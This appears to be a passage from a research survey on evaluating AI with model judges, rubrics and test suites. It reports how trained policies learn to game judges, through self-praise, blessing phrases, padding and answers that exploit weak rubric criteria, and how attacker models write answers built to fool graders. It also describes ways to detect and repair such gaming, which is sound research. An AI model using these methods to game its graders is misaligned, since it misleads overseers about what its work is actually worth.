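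Judges varied widely in how often the ten answers fooled them. On questions from many academic subjects, the answers fooled Llama 3 70B 66.2% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, OpenAI's o1 0.9% and Claude 4 0.7%. On a second set of questions, however, one of the answers fooled o1 10.8% of the time. Larger models were not always harder to fool. On the first set, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 51.4% of the answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 9.0%.

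The researchers also tested a repair. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong and added the results to 160,000 existing training examples. Two judges trained on the enlarged set accepted almost none of the near-empty answers on most tests, though on the second set of questions the larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time. The smaller judge's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers remained high (kappa 0.90). Asking a judge without this training to reason first, or taking a majority vote over its verdicts, did not reliably help. The repair covers a known kind of failure, and the tests do not show how the retrained judges would handle a different one.

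### Dating the start of reward hacking

An optimiser can find a judge's preferences without being told what they are. In one of Wahi's projects, an optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent explained contract problems in the judge's favoured vocabulary. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding the problems.

In most training runs nobody can say when such gaming began, because the true quality is unknown and the judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, called CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks for a chosen feature. The reward in training is

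reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The researchers can therefore follow the clean score separately while the policy trains on the sum.

They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. The four rewarded features were particular words, phrases of blessing (the "tone" bias), explicit self-praise and a fixed output format. They did a separate run for each feature on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, for a total of eight runs.

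Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the rewarded feature. They dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which both measures had crossed their thresholds. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Hacking appeared in six runs.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
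|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Depending on the thresholds, the fixed format starts anywhere between steps 301 and 443, while blessing phrases have a narrower range of 68 to 79.

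The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in the rest, measured before any hacking began. Within each set of tasks, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever features accompany them, so the policy soon produces the feature often enough to collect the bonus. Features that tend to accompany bad answers, as self-praise did, take longer to spread because the answers containing them earn less reward from the clean score.

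The pattern rests on few runs, and three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The order also does not hold across the two sets. Particular words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but a later start than two of the HealthBench runs. The pattern did persist in representative runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

No hacking appeared for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of these features in those tasks. A policy earns the bonus only when it produces the feature, so a longer run might still have found it.

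Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, except with the fixed format, which was also the hardest feature for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and each of the other three in at least 95%.

Training with the bonus led to lower scores on later tests than training on the clean score alone. On IFBench, whose instructions a program can check, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after clean training, while the three models that had hacked their VerInstruct rewards fell to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With bonuses of the same size, rewarding particular words left about a third of that gain, rewarding blessing phrases left almost none, and the model that learned self-praise fell to 36.1.

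On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with its own language-model judge, the scores of some hacked models fell little or not at all. The VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked model's habits also swayed the benchmark's judge, in which case checking with a second judge would not have revealed the damage.

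CHERRL's "clean" score comes from a language model with biases of its own, and the researchers chose the size of the added bias. Developers therefore cannot use CHERRL's dates for the start of hacking to predict when it will begin with a real judge. They can use the dates as a known answer for testing detection methods, such as the log-reading detector that Wang and colleagues built.

### What better judges, reference answers and panels can fix

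Defenders of language-model judges can argue that many of these failures involve weak or badly informed judges, and stronger models do make fewer mistakes. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct verdicts, Norman and colleagues measured agreement with those verdicts and found a kappa of 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Newer language-model judges are more accurate than GPT-4o, but their bias has not fallen to match. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the better answer to 65% of real user questions before any irrelevant change, and the 2026 judges did so for 72% to 80%. Averaged over all the bias tests, GPT-4o reacted wrongly to 8.7 of every 100 prompts beyond the number expected by chance, and the newer judges to between 8.6 and 11.3. The decline in position bias did not lower the average because other biases remained or grew.

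Developers can remove a position bias by asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the probabilities. This doubles the number of verdicts needed. It changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. But *Judging the Judges* found that swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on comparisons designed to mislead judges.

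Another approach is to give the judge information that the system under test does not have. Zhou and colleagues call this privileged information. It can be a worked solution, a guideline for the specific question or a description of an image. On RewardBench, where a judge must pick the answer people preferred, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%, removing about half of its errors. On the harder chat questions, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 89.7%. The researchers drew some of the guidelines from rated answers on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

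With this help, the share of errors that a preference for length could explain fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share for formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share that a preference for the judge's own answers could explain barely changed, from 43.3% to 45.5%. These percentages could rest on as few as 30 errors without the extra information and 11 with it, so small differences between them mean little. A judge also may not use the reference answer it is given. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the judges that accepted near-empty answers all had one.

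In a panel of judges from different developers, the other members can outvote a judge that is grading its own outputs. The panel's wider benefit depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they all fail on the same prompts.

Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes tended to sway different judges on the same prompts. The prompts that swayed typed decision models and those that swayed the 2026 language-model judges had a correlation of 0.95. Five of the eight typed decision models derive from the Qwen family, as does one of the language-model judges, but the other four language-model judges came from different developers. For changes of tone, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a language-model judge changed its verdict.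 A panel of different judges would therefore correct few of these errors.

Sending only doubtful cases to a second judge has a similar limit. In most of the tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9, so low confidence is a useful warning. But an emotional tone, or a citation on the better answer, also reversed high-confidence verdicts, which would not be sent to the second judge.

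## Rubrics: misjudged criteria, missing criteria and rubrics written by models

When a judge gives one overall verdict, developers cannot tell how much tone, length or accuracy contributed to it. A rubric shows them which requirements an answer met, but the total score can still mislead them if the grader misjudges a criterion or the rubric lacks one that matters.

### Computing a rubric score

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something a good answer contains and negative for something it should avoid. The grader returns gₖ = 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and gₖ = 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the score as

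R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ those with negative weights, and the last sum all of them. An answer earns the weight of each desirable feature it has and each undesirable feature it lacks.

Suppose a patient with a fever asks how to shower with a surgical wound.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call the clinic today | 5 | Yes | No |
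| Names two signs of wound infection | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the wound dry | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −4 | No | No |
| Score | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Answer A only tells the patient to call the clinic. Answer B gives sound advice about the wound but overlooks the fever, and it earns the same score. An empty answer would get 4/14, or 0.29, for not recommending antibiotics. If the grader mistakes B's list of infection signs for an instruction to call the clinic, B's score rises to 1.0.

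Other formulas give different scores for the same verdicts. HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. Under that formula, A and B would each score 0.5 and the empty answer would score 0. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same answers from one untrained model scored 0.212 under HealthBench's formula and 0.474 under the study's own.

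### The rubric and its judge form one evaluator

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators. In its example, a shop accepts returned electronics for 30 days. A judge with a vague instruction to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day limit. A criterion that states the 30-day limit would give the judge something definite to check.

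How well a rubric identifies the better answer also depends on the judge that applies it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several judges apply the same model-written rubrics to the pairs of answers in JudgeBench. The better answer received the higher score 62.1% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 73.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, counting ties as half.

Grading instructions also affect whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to credit a criterion only if the answer satisfied every part of it, except that one example is enough after "such as" or "including". An answer that mentions only fever would therefore satisfy a criterion about "signs of infection, such as fever, pus and spreading redness", though another prompt might require all three. A validation result applies to a particular combination of rubric, judge and instructions,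 and developers who change any of them need to validate again.

### Misjudged criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a rising rubric score came from the grader's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and scientific questions, once in each subject with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both subjects.

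The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it never supplied rewards. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions in its subject, and the training judge and the panel both graded its answers against the same rubrics.

Their exploitation rate looks only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one:

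exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

In the surgical wound example, suppose the training judge newly credits the first two criteria, with weights 5 and 3. If the whole panel rejects the first and at least one member accepts the second, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. A credit enters the numerator only if every panel member rejects it, so the rate is a conservative measure of wrong credits.

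With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

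The exploitation rate covers only the latest new credits, so a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the total improvement was false. The rate can also rise when genuine improvements run out, even if false credits continue at the same pace. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy was still better than at the start, but the training judge's score kept rising, so it gave no reason to stop training.

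Results were similar on HealthBench, which used a different judge, GPT-4.1. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316, so training with the weak judge produced about 60% of the strong judge's final gain.

The reference panel is also open to question. Medical and science experts had labelled about 3,200 criterion verdicts in each subject, on answers from older models. The panel members' agreement with those labels ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Judged against the experts' labels, there is no evidence that the panel was more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits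 that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may be disagreements between equally good graders.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Nearly all fell into three groups. The invented answers below illustrate them using one of the study's criteria, which requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

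In 36.0% of cases, the judges gave full credit to answers that met only part of a compound requirement, even though they had instructions to reject partial compliance. For example, an answer might say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but leave out the resulting dilution.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. For example, an answer might say only that haemoglobin levels often fall during pregnancy, and the judge would credit it with explaining the mechanism. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted an imprecise match, such as a statement that pregnancy affects the blood, which is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions.

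*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a real case of the second error. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The assistant says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits it with asking.

Fan and Yoon tested how far such credits depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion in question, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini therefore withdrew only 11 more credits per 100 when the required content was deleted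 than when general statements were, and GPT-5.4-mini withdrew 25 more. Any traces of the required content that GPT-5.5 left behind would inflate the 82.0% and 69.8% figures.

One false credit can change which answer a policy learns to prefer. These studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. Answers A and B about the wound both deserve 0.64, so training should favour neither. If the judge wrongly credits B with telling the patient to call, B scores 1.0 and the average rises to 0.82. Training then pushes the policy towards B and away from A, the only answer that mentions the clinic.

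### Missing criteria

Accurate grading cannot make up for a requirement missing from the rubric. To test for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. When given the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

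The judges without rubrics rated five separate qualities from 1 to 7 and then gave an overall rating.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The answers had grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and they contained more incorrect claims.

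Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' balance is the cause. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things to include, such as facts, warnings and formatting, and only 8.6% was on errors and other things to avoid. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could be false, bloated or irrelevant. During training, the policy's score rose from 27.6% to 42.5% of the weight on things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% of the weight on things to avoid.

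HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the first set. That difference fits the explanation, but the prompts also differed. The researchers did not retrain with a different balance, so their evidence is correlational. They also trained only once in each configuration, using models from a 2024 family.

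The judges without rubrics may also have rated long answers too low. Their instructions included a scale for conciseness and required them to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding so heavily that they chose worse answers over padded ones. A similar bias could explain part of the 78.4%, though it less obviously explains the lower ratings on factual correctness.

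### Easy criteria can make up for a critical one

A rubric can include the critical requirement and still give it too little influence, as the tie between answers A and B shows. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this explanation by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how the reward combines them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, with three runs per method, and gave each trained model two scores on HealthBench. The "coverage" score uses criteria specific to each conversation. The "appropriateness" score uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

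When the reward was the usual weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. Two judges that used no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%.

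The incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the wound example, one group might contain the call to the clinic and the warning against antibiotics, with a combined weight of 9, and the other might contain the two wound-care criteria, with a combined weight of 5. Answer A would still score 9/14, but Answer B would drop to 5/14 because it fails the first group.

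Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of it. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the loss. The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0.

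These experiments are stronger causal evidence than the earlier correlations, but they leave most of the loss unexplained. ProRubric's policy still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model rather than a clinician applied the physicians' criteria. In writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the policies trained on the weighted sum, perhaps because a single missed decision rarely ruins an answer in those tasks.

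### Rubrics written by models

Training needs thousands of rubrics, and a model can write one for a few cents. The simplest method is to show a model the prompt and ask for criteria. The RubricHub pipeline also shows the model reference answers. These answers can supply facts the model lacks, but criteria that follow one reference too closely may penalise other good answers.

Model-written rubrics can be too easy to satisfy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, replacing human-curated rubrics with generated ones raised the average score of 22 models by 17.9 points, and the best model reached 95.2%. In the ranking, 18 of the 22 models moved by one place or less. Generated rubrics may therefore be good enough for choosing among these models, but their scores overstate how many of the experts' requirements a model meets.

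*RubricBench* (2026) tests how rubrics affect judges' accuracy in choosing between answers. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 38.8% of the time without a rubric and 57.8% with one it had written itself. Human-written rubrics brought a further gain of about 26%, similar for small and leading judges. The judges could apply good criteria but did not reliably come up with them.

Model-written criteria sometimes lead to higher scores than human-curated ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) gave writing models feedback based on different sets of criteria and scored their revisions. With criteria from the model Kimi-K2, three versions of DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.809, 0.855 and 0.849, compared with 0.803, 0.824 and 0.838 with human-curated criteria. For another writing model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human-curated criteria worked best. A model scored the revisions, so these small differences could partly reflect its biases.

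### Learning rubrics from preferences

Developers can also derive criteria from preference pairs, in which people have marked one of two answers as better. Roy and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from each of four datasets. For each pair, a model listed 5 to 15 differences between the answers. A clustering procedure then grouped similar differences, and a model rewrote each group as one criterion. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, from which the researchers selected 20.

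Some criteria distinguish answers without showing which is better. For example, most pairs of answers may differ in length even though people prefer the longer one only half the time. The researchers therefore kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer scored higher often enough. In a test across several sources of rubrics, this raised the judges' accuracy at predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%.

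Other methods use the preference labels differently. *CDRRM* (2026) discards a generated rubric if a judge using it does not choose the response that the human preferred. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write rubrics and another to predict preferences from them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to predict preferences correctly. *C2* (2026) measures whether each rubric moves a judge towards the human choice or away from it, and trains the judge to ignore rubrics that seem misleading.

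All these methods measure a rubric's quality by its agreement with human preferences. If people prefer confident but wrong answers, the resulting rubric can reward such answers. Preference data also contain few answers written to exploit the rubric, so a rubric can predict people's choices between ordinary answers well and still be easy to game.

For each criterion, Roy and colleagues had a model write answers meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which saw neither the score nor the strategy, decided whether they were real exploits. None of the six methods they compared was best at everything, and strong agreement between judges did not imply resistance to attack.

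They then used the successful attacks to rewrite the criteria, for example by stating what should not earn credit or capping the score when something essential was missing. They kept a rewrite only if it reduced successful attacks without making judges agree much less. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%.

### Attacking a rubric before training

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for rubrics that reward a dishonest answer over an honest one. Each of their 169 tasks pairs a set of documents with a question the documents cannot settle, so an honest answer has to explain why they can't. A hidden certificate for each task lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim. Another 48 tasks have answerable questions and can reveal rubrics that reward refusal too readily.

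A model first writes a rubric from the question and documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the attacker's answer and a prepared honest answer. An "oracle", also Claude Opus 5, then checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate.

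One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, although a lack of trials doesn't mean the probability is zero. It gave another 30 for stating a percentage and not hedging. The attacker scored 100 by answering 0.0%, while the honest answer, that the documents support no estimate, scored 36.

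The researchers tested 11 rubric-writing models on 150 of the tasks. The share of rubrics that attacks exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On a harder set of 45 tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. The rates are higher partly because this set contains only tasks on which attacks had beaten at least two of three reference models. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on the 45 tasks. This shows that safe rubrics exist, but anyone writing from a certificate already knows the limits of the evidence.

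A general instruction to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped only somewhat, and three of the models still wrote exploitable rubrics for 22%, 36% and 49% of the hard tasks. Whether a rubric is exploitable also depends partly on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks had some exploitable rubrics and some that were not.

The measured exploitation rates depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores the same and changed only the oracle. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They did not test whether the ranking of rubric writers would stay the same with a different oracle. The tasks were also designed to push models towards unsupported claims, so the rates do not estimate how often rubrics fail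 on ordinary prompts.

Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, uses attacks to repair rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. If a judge gives it full marks, a second judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks whether the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

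One example is a rubric about the capital of France that checks only for "Paris", so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a criterion for that error, though an answer with a different false remark might still pass.

The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricArmor averaged 77.09% over nine sets of comparisons, compared with 73.97% for the best alternative and 70.11% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Two small models trained to write rubrics, from *OpenRubrics* and the alternating method, scored 67.95% and 68.46%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out complete attacks. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, since on JudgeBench the average number of criteria rose only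 from 4.36 to 4.66.

Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on 2,000 user queries with rubrics from several methods. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, including every measure that controlled for length or style. They call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the policies may also have learned habits that both models rate highly.

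### Revising rubrics during training

A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy improves. Under GRPO, a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every score and so provides no training signal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes the opposite problem early in training, when a strict rubric may give every answer a low score. It updates the rubric writer and the policy together within each training step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches between updating the two according to how informative the rewards are. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate the answers with checks on their remaining differences, keeping the number of criteria and the maximum points the same. A score of 0.8 late in such a run may therefore reflect harder requirements than the same score at the start. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) simply leaves out random criteria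 during training.

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, revises the rubric between stages of training. Within a stage, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so a high score for satisfaction cannot make up for content the judge has marked as absent.

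At the end of a stage, the method changes the weights. It groups criteria of similar importance and multiplies each group's base weight by exp(τ), where

new τ = old τ + η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

and η sets the size of the step. If the policy fails 60% of a group's criteria, the average is 40% and η is 0.5, then τ rises by 0.1 and the group's weight by about 10.5%. Limits on τ prevent an optional extra from outweighing an essential requirement.

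The method also rewrites unclear criteria. For the stent patient, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a revision only if it preserves the initial rubric's meaning and brings the judge's verdicts closer to the reference verdicts on separate cases.

Compared with training on a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. It gained 2.46 to 3.19 points on the hard part of HealthBench. The PubMedQA result is more convincing because it does not depend on a rubric. However, the method adds a separate reward for including facts from the prompt's reference material, so it is unclear how much the revised rubrics contributed to the gains.

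A model that writes rubrics can game its own training if nothing constrains its language. *ARCO* (2026) trains such a model so that its scores for the steps of a task add up to the observed outcome. The model could reach the right total with meaningless text, so the method penalises it for moving far from its original language.

### Do learned rubrics close gaps or move them?

Repairing the criteria closed some gaps in these experiments. Successful attacks on Roy and colleagues' criteria fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, even though the attacker tailored its answers to the repaired wording, so the repairs did more than block old exploits. RubricArmor's rubrics also improved accuracy with five judges that were not used in the repairs.

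But a repair can only address defects that some model recognises. In RubricArmor, a single model acts as the attacker, the judge of defects, the repairer and the reviewer. More than half of the queries stop early because three rounds pass without an accepted revision. The rubric may be sound by then, or it may still have defects that the model can't notice. A policy in training produces far more answers than seven rounds of attack, and training can reward answers that exploit a defect even if the policy doesn't recognise it.

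Revising a rubric during training can take into account what the policy does, but what each method starts from limits what it can fix. MetaRubric preserves the requirements of the initial rubric, so it can make a criterion harder to misjudge but cannot add a missing one. *RARE* can add new checks, but it derives them from differences among the policy's current answers, which will not reveal a false claim that every answer contains.

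## Test suites and scoring scripts as measures of progress

A test suite runs a model's work and records the results, so it avoids the misreadings that inflate rubric scores. The tone of an answer does not affect its verdict, and the same code usually gets the same verdict each time. Developers therefore rely on executable graders, programs that run an output or compare it with a stored answer, for much of their evidence of progress in programming and computer security. But an executable grader checks only what its author thought to check, and the model may be able to access the grader itself.

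### From a task to a verdict

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported fault that a programmer later fixed, adding tests at the same time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading procedure. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, a program runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. It also runs regression tests, which passed before and should still pass. The model earns credit only if every test passes.

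One problem comes from Django, a tool for building websites, whose username rule wrongly allowed names to end with a line break. A test for this fault could submit such a name and check that the rule rejects it. Code that rejected every username would also pass, so a regression test would have to confirm that ordinary names still work. A model could pass both tests and still mishandle a kind of name that neither covers, or add a hundred needless lines that someone later has to maintain.

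Snorkel AI, a data company, publishes results for a benchmark that measures some aspects of code quality that pass rates miss. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints and tracks how bloated and wordy the code becomes. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9% of the checkpoints on the "core" measure but only 14.3% on the "strict" measure. GPT-6 Astra, at the same effort setting, scored similarly, at 69.4% and 16.3%, but its verbosity score was 0.158, compared with 0.376 for Sol. Someone who saw only the pass rates would think the two models' code was about equally good. The ranking also depends on the measure used, as Claude Opus 5.5 beat both models on the core measure, with 74.0%, but trailed Astra on the strict one.

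### Lenient tests and strict tests

A test suite can credit wrong work or reject correct work. Suppose a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, and the tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share a of wrong ones. The measured pass rate is

p = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

The table compares a lenient suite that accepts 10% of wrong solutions with a strict suite that rejects 16% of correct ones.

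| Tasks truly solved | Pass rate, lenient tests | Pass rate, strict tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 17% |
| 50% | 55% | 42% |
| 90% | 91% | 76% |

Lenient tests accept some wrong work, so they inflate scores mostly at the start, when models are weak and produce the most of it. Scores under strict tests are too low, mostly at the end, because those tests reject some correct work. Even a perfect model would score only 84% on the strict suite, so progress would appear to stall while models were still improving.

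If the error rates stay constant, both kinds of test understate the improvement. Between the first row and the last, the true gain is 70 points, but the measured gain is 63 points with lenient tests and 59 with strict ones. False progress appears when the error rates change. If models learn which wrong solutions pass, a rises. When a rises from 10% to 50%, the score of a model that still solves half the tasks rises from 55% to 75%. Strict tests can also produce false progress if models learn the arbitrary details that the tests require and r falls.

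### Two audits of coding benchmarks

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers filter the original SWE-bench and published 500 of its problems as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress on this set had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were at fault, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

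Most of the flaws made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests looked for a function whose name was not in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. In one case, the programmer's change had fixed three faults, but the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

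The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, because the audit left out 362 problems. The audit was also unlikely to find lenient tests, which accept wrong solutions, because these tend to belong to problems that models pass. If the 82 problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, which is only slightly higher than the best score at the time.

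Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests checked for a parameter that the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the six-month gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

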